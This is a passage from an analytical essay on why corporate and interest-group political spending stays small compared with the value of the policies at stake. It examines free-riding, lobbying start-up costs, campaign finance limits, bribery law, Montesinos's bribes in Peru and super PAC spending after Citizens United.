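The $2 shirt tariff costs society $20 million a year, so at this rate politicians would want $980 million for it, far more than the $90 million the factories gain. A much smaller tariff might still be worth buying, because reducing the tariff shrinks the harm faster than the factories' gain. The factories would do best with a tariff of about 8 cents, which would cause about $32,000 of harm. Politicians would want $1.6 million for it, and the factories would gain $3.2 million. This could explain why American trade barriers are low, but the factories would be paying half of their gain, and actual contributions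 are a far smaller share.

The sugar programme fits this explanation even less well. The General Accounting Office estimated that in 1998 it cost consumers $2 billion and gained producers $1 billion, a net loss of $1 billion. If politicians required $49 in contributions for each dollar of net loss, they would have wanted $49 billion a year, but the industry gave $2.8 million over two years. If Goldberg and Maggi's estimate is even roughly right, something other than contributions sustains the programme.

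The estimate should be treated with caution, however. Goldberg and Maggi inferred the weight on welfare from the pattern of trade barriers and used contributions only to identify which industries had a lobby, so the price of $49 for a dollar of harm is implied, not observed. Their data cover only manufacturing in a single year, and measure the share of imports subject to a barrier but not how restrictive the barrier is. The weights also differ between countries. *Endogenous Tariffs in a Common-Agency Model* (2013) estimates that in India contributions count for a third as much as welfare, which implies a price of about $3.

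### Rival buyers

If favours are as cheap as they are in these models, they should attract more buyers, which should drive up the price. Dal Bó concedes that his nearly free offer stops working when a second buyer competes for the same vote.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows how a rival changes the calculation. In its model, one side buys votes first, and the other then has a last chance to buy some of them back. Suppose the 101 members care only about the payments, and an opponent would spend up to $1 million to defeat the bill. If the first buyer pays exactly 51 members, the opponent needs to win back only one, so the first buyer has to pay each of the 51 at least $1 million, for a total of at least $51 million.

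The first buyer spends less by buying more votes than the bill needs. With 60 members on the first buyer's side, the opponent has to win back ten and can offer each of them at most $100,000, so the first buyer needs only $6 million. If the first buyer pays all 101 members, the opponent has to win back 51, and the first buyer can keep them all for about $19,600 each, or about $2 million in total. Even this cheapest plan costs almost twice the $1 million the opponent would be willing to spend, whereas without an opponent the votes would cost almost nothing.

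Dal Bó's answer is that the opponent will stay out if it has to spend something to join the contest and expects the bidding to use up whatever it could gain. The first buyer can then go on paying very little. But buyers who want a different favour can still enter. Steelmakers, for example, can ask for their own without bidding against sugar growers, so cheap favours should lead more industries to seek them.

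Favours can therefore stay cheap only if those who would lose from them don't offer politicians money to oppose them. The sugar programme cost consumers $2 billion in 1998. If consumers had been ready to spend 1 percent of that, or $20 million, on a vote to end the programme, Groseclose and Snyder's reasoning implies that the industry would have needed about $40 million to guarantee its majority in the House. The industry gave $2.8 million over the election cycle.

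## The view that those who would gain cannot combine or get started

The sugar programme cost American consumers $2 billion in 1998, or about $7 each. A $20 million campaign against it would have cost each of them 7 cents. But no single payment would have changed the result, and people who paid nothing would also have got cheaper sugar.

The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general argument in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. If everyone in a group benefits from a policy whether or not they helped pay for it, each member prefers to leave the cost to the others. The group then spends less than would serve its members' interests, and Olson expected large groups to have the most trouble. He thought companies are politically active because many industries are small groups, and some firms are big enough to gain even if they pay for everything themselves.

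### What a hundred firms would spend

A single firm seeking a policy worth V, with a chance of winning of X/(X + k), should spend √(Vk) − k. Now suppose that n equal firms share the benefit and that X is what they spend together. Another dollar from any of them still raises the chance of winning by k/(X + k)², but the firm that pays it receives only V/n if the policy passes. Firms therefore stop spending when

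(V/n) · k/(X + k)² = 1, which gives X = √(Vk/n) − k.

The table shows the results when V is $1 billion and k is $1 million.

| Firms sharing the benefit | Total spending | Chance of winning | Industry's return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.6 million | 97% | $1 |
| 10 | $9 million | 90% | $10 |
| 100 | $2.2 million | 68% | $100 |
| 1,000 | Nothing | 0% | $1,000 |

An industry of a hundred firms spends about $28 million less on politics than a single firm would, and gives up about $285 million in expected benefits. Another dollar of spending would bring the industry $100, but the firm that paid it would get back only $1. Free-riding can therefore explain, as weak influence alone cannot, why sensible firms pass up a very high marginal return.

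Kang's estimates assume that each coalition of energy companies spent the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole. If the companies were free-riding on one another, they spent less than that, and their lobbying was more effective than Kang estimated.

The formula assumes that the firms are equal, decide separately and take one another's spending as given. It also assumes that lobbying costs nothing to start, that opponents don't respond, and that firms that pay get no more of the benefit than firms that don't. The formula gives only total spending, so one firm might pay all $2.2 million.

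Firms spend more in total when they would benefit unequally. If one firm would receive 30 percent of the benefit and seventy others 1 percent each, the large firm would spend about $16.3 million and the others nothing. Total spending therefore depends more on the size of the largest share than on the number of firms.

Free-riding alone can't explain why the sugar industry spent only $192,000. If 17 equal organisations had shared the benefit, one for each sugar PAC in 1998, they would have stopped at that total only if k had been about $125, which is still tiny.

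### Citizens, billionaires and Exxon

In *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds*, Scott Alexander argues that ordinary citizens, billionaires and companies all face this problem. He estimates that Bernie Sanders, a presidential candidate known for attracting small donations, had received about $2 per supporter. Someone who spends $2 on almonds gets $2 worth of almonds, but $2 given to Sanders achieves nothing unless millions of other people give too. Alexander thinks companies also hold back because their competitors would benefit from a better law without paying for it.

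Free-riding is a good explanation of why citizens don't give more to politics, and those who do give probably enjoy taking part. A review in Law & Liberty of the political scientist Lee Drutman's work on lobbying reports that businesses spend about 34 times as much on it as unions and groups representing broad interests, such as consumers and taxpayers, combined. Free-riding therefore also helps to explain why those who lose from cheap political favours so rarely spend money to oppose them.

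The argument is weaker for large companies. Alexander's example is the oil company Exxon Mobil, which had annual revenue of about $280 billion. If regulation threatened 5 percent of that, he writes, the company should be willing to spend 4 percent, or about $11 billion, to prevent it. One reader replied that a company this rich could pay alone and still profit. Another objected that Alexander should have used Exxon's profits, which were closer to $20 billion.

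The amount at stake is smaller when measured by profits, but the first reader's point still holds. If regulation would cut Exxon's profits by 5 percent, or $1 billion, and k is $1 million, the company should spend about $30.6 million to prevent it, even if no other oil company contributes. Alexander puts its actual spending at about $1 million per election cycle, which probably excludes lobbying. Free-riding can explain why smaller oil companies leave politics to Exxon, but not why Exxon would spend so little. The same applies to billionaires, some of whom now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their own.

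Alexander also notes that Tumblr, a social media site with 400 million monthly visitors and much political discussion, sold for $3 million. Anyone who wanted to influence those visitors could have bought the site alone. But Alexander adds that Tumblr had already driven away many users by trying to censor them. This suggests that the site's political influence was hard to buy at any price, which is a different explanation from free-riding.

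### Managers who do not share the gain

The reader who corrected the Exxon figures also pointed out that the company's chief executive would probably lose his job if a huge political gamble failed, but would be in much less danger from mediocre results in the oil business.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million for an even chance of gaining $1 billion. The expected profit is $490 million. If the chief executive's pay rises by $1 for every $1,000 of profit, she can expect to gain $490,000. But if the plan fails, she has a 10 percent chance of being dismissed and losing a year's pay of $9.9 million, the median for S&P 500 chief executives. Her expected loss from dismissal is $495,000, which is more than her expected gain, so she turns down the plan.

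This could explain why companies avoid spectacular political gambles. It is a less convincing explanation of why a company that already spends $10 million a year on politics doesn't spend $12 million, since few people would notice the difference.

### The cost of starting

Even a company that would gain from lobbying on its own may never start, because it first has to find suitable lobbyists, teach them about its business, learn the legal rules and work out which officials matter.

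Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent of them lobbied at any point during that period. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had lobbied the year before. Companies that lobbied had about four times the sales of those that didn't. Among companies that lobbied, though, size was only weakly related to spending, as one would expect if a fixed cost kept smaller companies out.

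A company with a lasting interest in policy might lobby every year even if it cost nothing to start. Kerr and colleagues therefore controlled for differences between companies, and still found that lobbying in one year raised the chance of lobbying in the next by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method.

They also studied what happened when Congress let an increase in the annual limit on H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, expire in 2004, on a date set years earlier. The limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000. In a group of 171 companies with many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent in a year. Every company that lobbied on it in 2004 had already lobbied on some issue in 2003. Some of these companies hardly used the visas, while companies that depended on the visas but had never lobbied mostly did not start. Among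 the 3,260 companies, only Nike started lobbying on skilled immigration in 2004–2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

Free-riding could produce the same pattern if the newcomers left the work to large technology companies or to groups such as Compete America, which formed around the issue. Start-up costs make free-riding worse. In the industry of a hundred equal firms, suppose one firm pays the full $2.2 million, plus $1 million to set up an office. It can expect a profit of about $3.7 million, while each of the others can expect about $6.8 million without spending anything. Every firm would gain by going first, but would gain more if another firm did.

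Kerr and colleagues could not estimate the start-up cost in dollars. The median company that lobbied spent $164,000 a year, and the median newcomer started at $74,000. If the start-up cost is similar to these sums, it could keep out companies with little at stake, but not one that expects to gain $10 million. It also can't explain why the companies that have already paid it, which supply nearly all the money, spend so little.

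### How companies learn to lobby

Some companies may not realise what they could gain from lobbying. For *The Business Of America is Lobbying*, Drutman (2012) interviewed 60 lobbyists and traced the lobbying of S&P 500 companies from 1981 to 2005. He argues that a company often starts lobbying in Washington because of a threat, and that the lobbyists it hires then show its managers other uses for politics. About 97 percent of companies with a Washington lobbyist still had one a year later.

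Drutman found that lobbying in four industries stayed high or kept growing after Congress had settled the main disputes. Drug companies, for example, won a 2003 law that added prescription coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, but did not let the government negotiate bulk prices. One estimate put the law's value to them at $242 billion over ten years. They kept lobbying and the following year won a $5.6 billion programme for medical defences against biological and other weapons.

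Brookings' *America's lobbying addiction* objects that some of the growth in lobbying was a response to danger. Tobacco companies increased their lobbying spending more than any other industry between 1981 and 2004. They faced a threat to their existence in that period, so they had little need for lobbyists to teach them that politics mattered.

Lobbyists also have reason to exaggerate the value of their work, and managers depend on them for information about Washington. Drutman notes that lobbying may therefore benefit the lobbyist rather than the company. Political spending may be too low at companies without lobbyists and too high at those with many.

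If ignorance were the main reason for low spending, spending should rise as companies learn. Lobbying grew by 77 percent after inflation between 1998 and 2008, and Drutman expected it to continue growing. But after inflation, reported spending was about the same in 2025 as in 2009. Organisations reported $3.47 billion for 2009, which is about $5.2 billion in 2025 prices, and between $5.1 billion and $5.3 billion for 2025. Some growth may have moved into unreported work, but if not, companies seem to have stopped increasing their lobbying while it was still very small compared with the policies at stake.

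### Industries with few firms

Olson's argument implies that companies with few competitors should be more active in politics than companies of the same size with many. Suppose every firm in an industry would gain $10 million from a policy. The formula gives total spending of about $2.2 million whether the industry has ten firms or a hundred, so the average firm would spend $216,000 if there were ten and $21,600 if there were a hundred.

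Hansen, Mitchell and Drope (2005), in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action*, tested Olson's prediction that companies in concentrated industries are more politically active. They studied about a thousand large companies in the 1999–2000 election cycle, using eight measures of market structure, including the combined market share of the largest firms. None of the measures showed that companies in concentrated industries were more likely to lobby or to have an active PAC. Only four of the earlier studies they reviewed had found even mixed support for the prediction.

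The result is similar outside the United States. In *Lobbying and the collective action problem*, Barber, Pierskalla and Weschle (2014) used World Bank surveys of at least 29,000 companies in up to 74 countries. They found no evidence that companies in concentrated industries were more likely to lobby or to join a business association.

These results count against Olson's prediction, but they do not rule out free-riding. Companies that dominate a market may need less government help because they can raise prices themselves. Most of the tests also combine lobbying for shared benefits with lobbying for private ones. In Tullock's lottery, ten equal rivals for an exclusive $1 billion licence spend $900 million in total. If they would share the $1 billion, as with a tariff, they spend only $9 million in total when k is $1 million. Adding firms increases total spending on the licence but reduces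 it on the tariff, so the effects could cancel out in tests that combine both kinds of lobbying.

Studies of mergers support Olson more. If two of ten equal firms merge, the new firm receives 20 percent of any shared benefit. With V at $1 billion and k at $1 million, the merger would raise total spending from $9 million to about $13.1 million. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied American mergers from 1999 to 2017 and found large, lasting increases in lobbying afterwards by both companies and trade associations. Some companies also set up their first in-house lobbying teams.

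Following companies through mergers avoids some of the difficulty of comparing very different industries. But a merger creates a larger company, which can more easily afford an office in Washington and may attract more attention from regulators. The increase in lobbying is therefore consistent with both free-riding and start-up costs.

### Trade associations

A trade association can reduce both problems by collecting dues from many companies to pay for one shared staff of lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce says 96 percent of its members have 100 employees or fewer. Most of them could hardly afford their own lobbyists.

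Associations still have to persuade companies to pay. If all one hundred equal firms joined an association that spent the full $30.6 million, each would owe about $306,000. A firm that left would save that amount and reduce its own expected benefit by only about $3,000. To keep it, the association would have to offer members-only services worth about $303,000 or penalize it for leaving. Olson called such rewards and penalties selective incentives. *Political Representation in Concentrated Industries* adds that even identifying everyone who would benefit is expensive in an industry with many producers.

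In the World Bank data, 84 percent of German companies belonged to a business association or chamber of commerce, but only 3 percent said they had lobbied the government in the previous two years. Membership doesn't prove that associations have overcome free-riding, because companies may join for other services and the associations may spend very little on politics.

Associations also don't simply replace companies' own lobbying. Hansen and colleagues found that over 70 percent of politically active companies belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13 percent of inactive companies. Drutman suggests that large companies work on industry-wide issues partly because they want to shape the details. For example, a clothing manufacturer might support a tariff that helps all its competitors while lobbying for the highest rate on the kind of shirt it makes.

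### Benefits for one company

Free-riding is a problem in lobbying for tariffs, price supports and other policies that help a whole industry. But a company that wants its own contract or tax break would receive the whole benefit, so it can't leave the work to others. Hansen and colleagues found that companies were more likely to lobby if they had more government contracts or were more involved in federal court cases over regulation. Much business lobbying is therefore probably for benefits to a single company, which free-riding doesn't affect.

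In *The Business of America is Lobbying* (2015), Drutman argues that such lobbying has become more important. In the 1970s companies fought together against a proposed consumer protection agency and changes to labour law. As they hired more lobbyists of their own, they pursued narrower aims. Drutman writes that most business leaders now think the tax code is bad for the economy, but no company wants to be the first to offer up its own tax breaks. As Olson's argument predicts, companies work hard for private benefits and neglect a reform that would help them all.

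The available evidence suggests that free-riding is not the main reason for low spending. If it were, companies would spend much closer to what a policy is worth when they alone would benefit. Defence contracts go to particular firms, yet contractors' political contributions looked small compared with the value of the contracts, even after a rough allowance for production costs and for contracts that contributions couldn't change.

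A study of corporate taxes by Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, which Barber and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. It found that a 1 percent increase in a company's lobbying spending lowered its effective tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. In Kerr and colleagues' data, the average company that lobbied spent $475,000 a year, so a 1 percent increase would cost $4,750. If that company had $1 billion in taxable profit, it would save $5 million to $16 million in tax.

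The estimate cannot hold for large changes, since even its lower end implies that a company could eliminate a 35 percent tax rate by increasing its lobbying by 70 percent. Companies that already have valuable tax breaks may also lobby more to protect them, which would make lobbying look more effective than it is. But even if the true saving were a hundredth of the lower estimate, the company would still save $50,000 by spending $4,750. It would not have to share that saving with competitors, and it has already paid the cost of starting, so neither free-riding nor start-up costs can explain why it doesn't spend more.

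## The view that law, broken promises and voters hold spending down

A company that wants its own tax break doesn't have to share the gain with competitors, but it may still have reasons to spend little. The law may stop it from paying more, the politician may fail to deliver the tax break, and voters who find out about the favour may punish the politician.

### Limits on gifts

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the campaign finance laws. The table shows the main limits for the 2026 elections, from its *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

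| Donor | To a candidate, per election | To a national party committee, per year | To state and local party committees, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $3,500 | $44,300 | $10,000 |
| PAC that supports several candidates | $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Contribution limits apply separately to primaries and general elections, so across the two an individual can give a candidate up to $7,000 and a PAC can give up to $10,000. These limits don't apply to gifts to super PACs.

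The law also used to limit what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, such as by paying for a campaign's advertisements. In 2026 the limit for a national party committee was $130,600 for a House candidate and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that these limits violated the right to free speech. In their view, campaign money may be restricted only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. They thought three other rules were enough for that purpose: limits on gifts to candidates, public disclosure, and a rule that counts money a donor sends to a candidate through a party as a gift to the candidate.

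Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, described how a donor could now get round the $7,000 limit. A candidate can set up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and all 50 state parties, and a donor can write it a single cheque for

$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300.

Most state parties quickly pass their shares on to the national party, which can now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. The candidate can therefore benefit from almost 80 times the official limit. The majority replied that any agreement to direct the money to a candidate would break the rule on gifts sent through a party. Kagan answered that the donor doesn't need to give instructions, because the party already wants to help a candidate who raises so much.

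The law firm Covington, in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), points out that the limits on corporate PACs and on individuals' gifts to candidates and parties remain in force. Donors could write the same $551,300 cheque before the ruling. The ruling makes that cheque more useful to the candidate but doesn't let anyone give more.

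### Why the limits explain little

Most donors stay far below the limits. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates in 2000 were at or near the $10,000 maximum, and the average was $1,700. If PACs had given the maximum to every candidate they supported, they would have given six times as much. If all 2,300 active corporate, union and trade PACs had given the maximum to each of about 420 members of Congress seeking re-election, they would have given nearly $10 billion, about 40 times the actual total.

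The last figure overstates how much more PACs could have given. Each would have needed $4.2 million, and a company may not use its own money for its PAC's gifts. To raise that much, a PAC would have needed 420 managers or shareholders to each give the maximum of $5,000 a year for two years. The rule about where a PAC's money comes from may therefore restrict companies more than the limit on each gift the PAC makes.

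Companies spent less on politics than the law allowed. They could pay their PACs' running costs, yet PACs spent about $300 million of their donors' money on overhead and other activities, slightly more than they spent on candidates. If companies, unions and associations had paid those costs themselves, their PACs could have given candidates almost twice as much without raising more money. At the time, companies could also give unlimited sums from their own funds to certain party accounts, but few gave much.

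A contribution limit can hold spending down even if few gifts come close to it. Suppose a politician would lose support worth $50,000 by doing a PAC a favour. A PAC that may give only $10,000 can't make up for that loss, so it might give $1,700 to stay on good terms, or nothing at all.

This is the best defence of the legal explanation, but it doesn't apply to lobbying, which has no spending limit. It also doesn't fit the period when Tullock first asked his question. The law had barred companies from giving to federal candidates since 1907, but before the reforms of 1974 their owners and executives could personally give as much as they liked. Campaigns in 1972 still cost only about $200 million.

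The limit on a PAC's gifts is still $10,000, and inflation has cut its real value almost in half since 2000, so more PACs may reach it now. But Bombardini and Trebbi wrote in 2025 that the limits on corporate PACs were "often not binding".

### What bribery law forbids

A bribe is a payment that an official accepts, or agrees to accept, in return for being influenced in an official act. A gratuity is a reward for an act the official has already performed, given without an earlier agreement. A federal official faces up to 15 years in prison for taking a bribe and up to two years for taking an illegal gratuity.

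In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the main federal law on bribery of state and local officials doesn't cover gratuities. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city bought five rubbish trucks from a local company for about $1.1 million. The following year the company gave him a cheque for $13,000. He said it was for consulting work, but a jury convicted him of taking an illegal gratuity, and the Court overturned the conviction. An official who agrees to a reward in advance and collects it later is still taking a bribe, but prosecutors have to prove the agreement. State and local governments can ban gratuities under their own laws.

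Good, Junck and colleagues (2024), in *US Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Does Not Criminalize Gratuities*, describe that ruling as the latest in a series since at least 2010 that narrowed the anti-corruption laws. Campaign donations are even harder to prosecute. According to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Make Bribery Even Easier?*, the Court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors must prove the politician explicitly promised to act, or not to act, in return for the donation.

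P.G. Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati councillor convicted of bribery and extortion in 2022, argued on appeal that prosecutors had not proved such a promise. IBTimes UK's *PG Sittenfeld Pardon In Spotlight Almost A Year After Trump Clemency* (2026) reports that President Trump then pardoned him. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the ruling against him so that a lower court could consider dropping the case. It did not decide how explicit a promise must be.

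Bribery law can explain why few people try to buy favours openly, but not why favours are cheap, which is Tullock's puzzle. An official who risks 15 years in prison should ask for more money, so the law should lead to fewer deals at higher prices.

### Promises that no court will enforce

Courts will not enforce a bribed official's promise to act, or a politician's hint that she would help a donor. Even if the favour becomes law, a later legislature can repeal it.

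Suppose the $2 shirt tariff would be worth $90 million a year to the factories for ten years, or $900 million in total, ignoring interest. The committee chair has a 50 percent chance of keeping her word, and if she does, the tariff has a 50 percent chance of passing. After each year in force, there is a 20 percent chance that Congress repeals it. If it passes, it will last on average for

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.46 years.

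The factories can therefore expect to gain ½ × ½ × 4.46 × $90 million, or about $100 million. Uncertainty cuts the most they would pay by almost 90 percent, but $100 million is still far more than industries usually spend. They would refuse to pay $1 million only if they thought their chance of getting the tariff was below about 0.25 percent.

*How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics*, political scientist Raymond La Raja's essay in a 2013 Cato Unbound debate, gives reasons why political spending might have a low chance of securing a policy. Strong parties leave individual members less freedom to make deals, and the American system gives opponents many places to block a new policy. If four bodies must approve a policy and each has a 50 percent chance of doing so, it has about a 6 percent chance of passing. La Raja also cites a study by Frank Baumgartner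 in which money accounted for less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying.

The same obstacles make an existing policy harder to repeal. As La Raja notes, defending the status quo is much cheaper and more effective than changing it. A favour that is already law is therefore fairly secure, which should make it worth more to the people who benefit. So unreliable promises don't explain why sugar growers spent so little to keep a favour they already had, though they may explain why companies spend little on new ones.

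Buyers and sellers can also find ways to make each other keep a promise. Kagan's dissent describes a deal between President Nixon and the dairy industry before the 1972 election. The administration had decided not to raise government support for milk prices, but Nixon changed his mind after meeting industry leaders. He told his aides to make the dairymen reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced the increase. The dairymen did so, Nixon announced the increase, and the money began to arrive. The pledge equaled about 1 percent of all campaign spending that year.

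Favours that need regular renewal are safer to buy, because a donor can stop giving if the favour ends and so loses little from a broken promise. Dairy producers had to get their subsidies renewed every year from 1996, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. Yet the industry's price supports were worth about 770 times its contributions.

### Opportunities that nobody takes

Companies may also stay out of politics because they expect a contest to cost more than the prize is worth. The law professor Francesco Parisi makes this argument in another essay from the 2013 debate, Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox*. His argument builds on the paradox in Tullock's 1980 paper, in which rivals lose money if they all compete.

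Suppose two firms can compete for a $1 billion prize and β, the power that turns spending into influence, is 3. If both compete, the contest formula has each spending $750 million for an even chance of winning, an average loss of $250 million. A firm that competes alone wins for almost nothing. If each firm enters 80 percent of the time, its rival can expect to break even by entering:

0.2 × $1 billion − 0.8 × $250 million = 0.

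Both firms then stay out 4 percent of the time, and the $1 billion prize goes unclaimed. Parisi is right that rational firms may sometimes ignore a valuable opportunity. But firms that only break even must spend as much as they win on average, which in this example is $960 million. For average spending to be only 1 percent of the prize, 99 percent of such prizes would have to go unclaimed, but the sugar growers, dairy farmers and drug companies all collected theirs.

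### Voters and hidden favours

Politicians could send the shirt factories a cheque for $90 million a year, but voters would easily understand what had happened. Suppose the members who supported it lost a million votes at the next election as a result. Winning those votes back would cost them $250 million at $250 a vote, the middle of the range that Bombardini and Trebbi estimated in 2007. The factories would gain only $180 million between elections, so no price would be acceptable to both sides.

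Few shoppers know that the tariff is why a shirt costs $12 instead of $10. If the tariff lost the members only 20,000 votes, $5 million would be enough to make up for those votes. The tariff wastes $20 million a year that the cheque would not, but politicians may prefer it because it is harder for voters to see.

Tullock used this idea in his 1989 book to explain low political spending. In his example, voters would object to a direct payment to bus drivers, so the city subsidises nearly empty buses instead. The drivers won't spend money lobbying for the part of the subsidy that is wasted.

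The argument explains why governments help interest groups so wastefully, but the effect is too small to explain why spending is so low. If the policy wastes 70 percent of a $10 million subsidy, the most the drivers would pay falls only to $3 million. The policy would have to waste 99.9 percent of the money to bring that down to $10,000. Hiding a favour may do more to reduce the lowest price a politician will accept, because she needs little compensation if few voters notice.

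Companies also worry about their reputations. La Raja argues that the press is so eager for scandal that a large political gift can seriously harm a company. He thinks this is why many companies support contribution limits and most had not given to super PACs. Bombardini and Trebbi add that companies may avoid public contributions for fear of customer boycotts or employee protests. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a boycott that cut sales by 0.1 percent would mean losing $20 million, about twice what such a company spends on politics in a year.

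Such fears probably push companies towards lobbying, charity and dark money, which attract less attention. But they don't explain why companies also spend so little through those channels.

### Bribes in Peru

Peru in the 1990s shows what politicians cost when the law hardly restrains the buyer. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of the intelligence service, ran much of the country for President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed legislators, judges and the owners of news media, and he kept receipts, contracts and videotapes. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records and later investigations to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000. The table gives the amounts in US dollars.

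| Who received the bribes | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many payments to them are missing from the records. Montesinos also gave people cars, jobs and help in court, so the cash figures understate the total value of what he gave.

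Bribery was illegal in Peru, but Montesinos had little to fear from the courts while he controlled so many judges. If the law were the main limit on political spending, legislators should have been able to charge him a lot. Instead, a majority in Congress cost less than 4 percent of the $8 million to $9 million a month that his bookkeeper said his agency was receiving in 2000.

McMillan and Zoido attribute the low price to the large number of possible sellers. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five others to stay where they were and spy for him. He needed only a few of the 69 opposition members, so anyone who asked for too much was easy to replace. One woman bargained for three weeks and got $50,000 a month, but that price also bought her husband, who was a mayor.

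Television owners had more bargaining power, because a single independent channel could expose Montesinos. They were also richer, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of one channel, said he had turned down $19 million. The government later took away his citizenship, so he could no longer own the channel, and a judge gave control to shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

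The absence of enforceable contracts did not keep these payments low. Montesinos usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who stopped cooperating would lose future income. One channel had to give him a letter of credit for $500,000 at the start of each month. He destroyed the letter once the channel had done what he wanted. Because of the tapes and receipts, he and the people he bribed could also ruin one another.

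The prices Montesinos paid suggest that he feared the public more than Congress or the courts. About 95 percent of households in Lima had a television, and he dismissed one serious newspaper because it printed only 80,000 copies. Public anger gave him a reason to spend more rather than less, and he spent ten times as much on television as on legislators. In September 2000, a small cable channel he had not bribed broadcast a tape of him paying a congressman $15,000. Other channels followed, and the government soon fell.

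Peru is an imperfect test of the legal explanation. Montesinos could threaten people as well as pay them, and no rival was bidding for the same votes. Both would have kept bribes low. About 1,600 people in his network later faced criminal charges, so taking his money was riskier than it had seemed. That risk should have made legislators ask for more, but they still sold their votes for a few times their salaries. Evidently, politicians can be bought cheaply even without contribution limits or effective bribery laws, if the buyer needs only some of them.

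## What happened when limits fell and single donors spent heavily

Four events since 2010 test the explanations for low political spending. Courts removed the limits on independent election spending in 2010. In 2025 President Trump began changing tariffs at short notice, which made influence over the government more valuable. Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2024 and 2026 elections without needing partners. In 2026 AI companies and their investors tried to influence who sits in Congress and met organised opposition.

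The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true. It leaves out the view that the gap is miscounted, which implies little about how spending would change.

| Explanation | Limits fall, 2010 | Policy upheaval, 2025 | Musk, 2024–2026 | AI super PACs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors give for satisfaction | Rich people give more, companies don't | Lobbying hardly changes | Gifts follow his views and wealth | Gifts follow donors' views |
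| Money buys little | Companies give little | Lobbying rises slightly | Large sums achieve little | Large sums achieve little |
| Politicians bargain from weakness | Influence rises more than spending | Prices rise if one person decides | He gains a lot cheaply | Reserves sway legislators, and rivals raise the price |
| Those who gain can't combine or start | Companies leave it to others | Companies rush to seek their own exemptions | He spends far more than companies | A few large donors pay |
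| Legal limits | Companies spend much more | No change | No clear prediction | Heavy spending |
| Voter anger | Companies stay out or hide | Companies lobby quietly | His support may hurt candidates | Donors avoid contested races |

### Citizens United and the super PACs

In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited amounts of their own money for or against candidates, as long as they did not coordinate with a campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Citizens United, 15 years later, drives historic ‘dark money’ in elections* stresses a second 2010 case, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, in which a federal court removed the limits on donations for independent spending. Together, the two rulings led to super PACs.

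Super PACs raised more than $5 billion for the 2024 elections, according to OpenSecrets, although some of this may be the same money passing from one super PAC to another. For-profit companies reported giving $461 million in gifts of $5,000 or more to super PACs and similar committees, equal to about 9 percent of that total, according to Public Citizen. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* warns that the company figure is probably too low, because companies can also give through dark money groups.

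Individuals responded far more strongly. According to NationofChange, billionaires spent about $16.6 million on federal elections in 2008 and $3 billion in 2024. The 2024 total was more than six times what companies reported giving that year. In a report filed in a federal court case, Braseth (2025) calculated that donors who gave over $1 million supplied 75 percent of the money super PACs received from individuals in 2024.

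Since 1976, billionaires had been free to spend as much as they liked on their own advertisements. In 2010 they gained the right to give unlimited sums to an organisation that already had staff, lawyers and advertising buyers. Their spending could therefore have increased as much because it was easier to get started as because the legal limit was looser. Their fortunes also grew over those years, which would increase their giving if they gave for satisfaction.

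The law changed much more for companies, which had previously been barred from using their own funds to pay for such advertisements. By the time they had given $517 million for the 2026 elections, their total since the ruling was $1.58 billion. Public Citizen later put the 2026 figure at $737 million, which would bring the total to about $1.8 billion, or little more than $100 million a year from all companies in the country combined.

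Crypto, technology and online betting companies supplied about $295 million of that $517 million, or 57 percent. All three industries have a lot to gain or lose from rules that governments are still writing. All other businesses, including banks, oil companies, drug companies and defence contractors, reported only about $220 million.

These sums are far smaller than the value of the policies at stake. If a tax cut saved four companies $200 million a year each, their combined savings would exceed what all American companies reported giving for the 2026 elections. Two years of lobbying at the 2025 rate cost about 14 times as much as those gifts.

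Legal limits therefore can't be the main reason companies spend so little on elections. Their behavior after the ruling doesn't show what the main reason is, because they would have stayed out whether they feared a backlash from customers, relied on competitors to spend, or expected little in return.

### The lobbying surge of 2025

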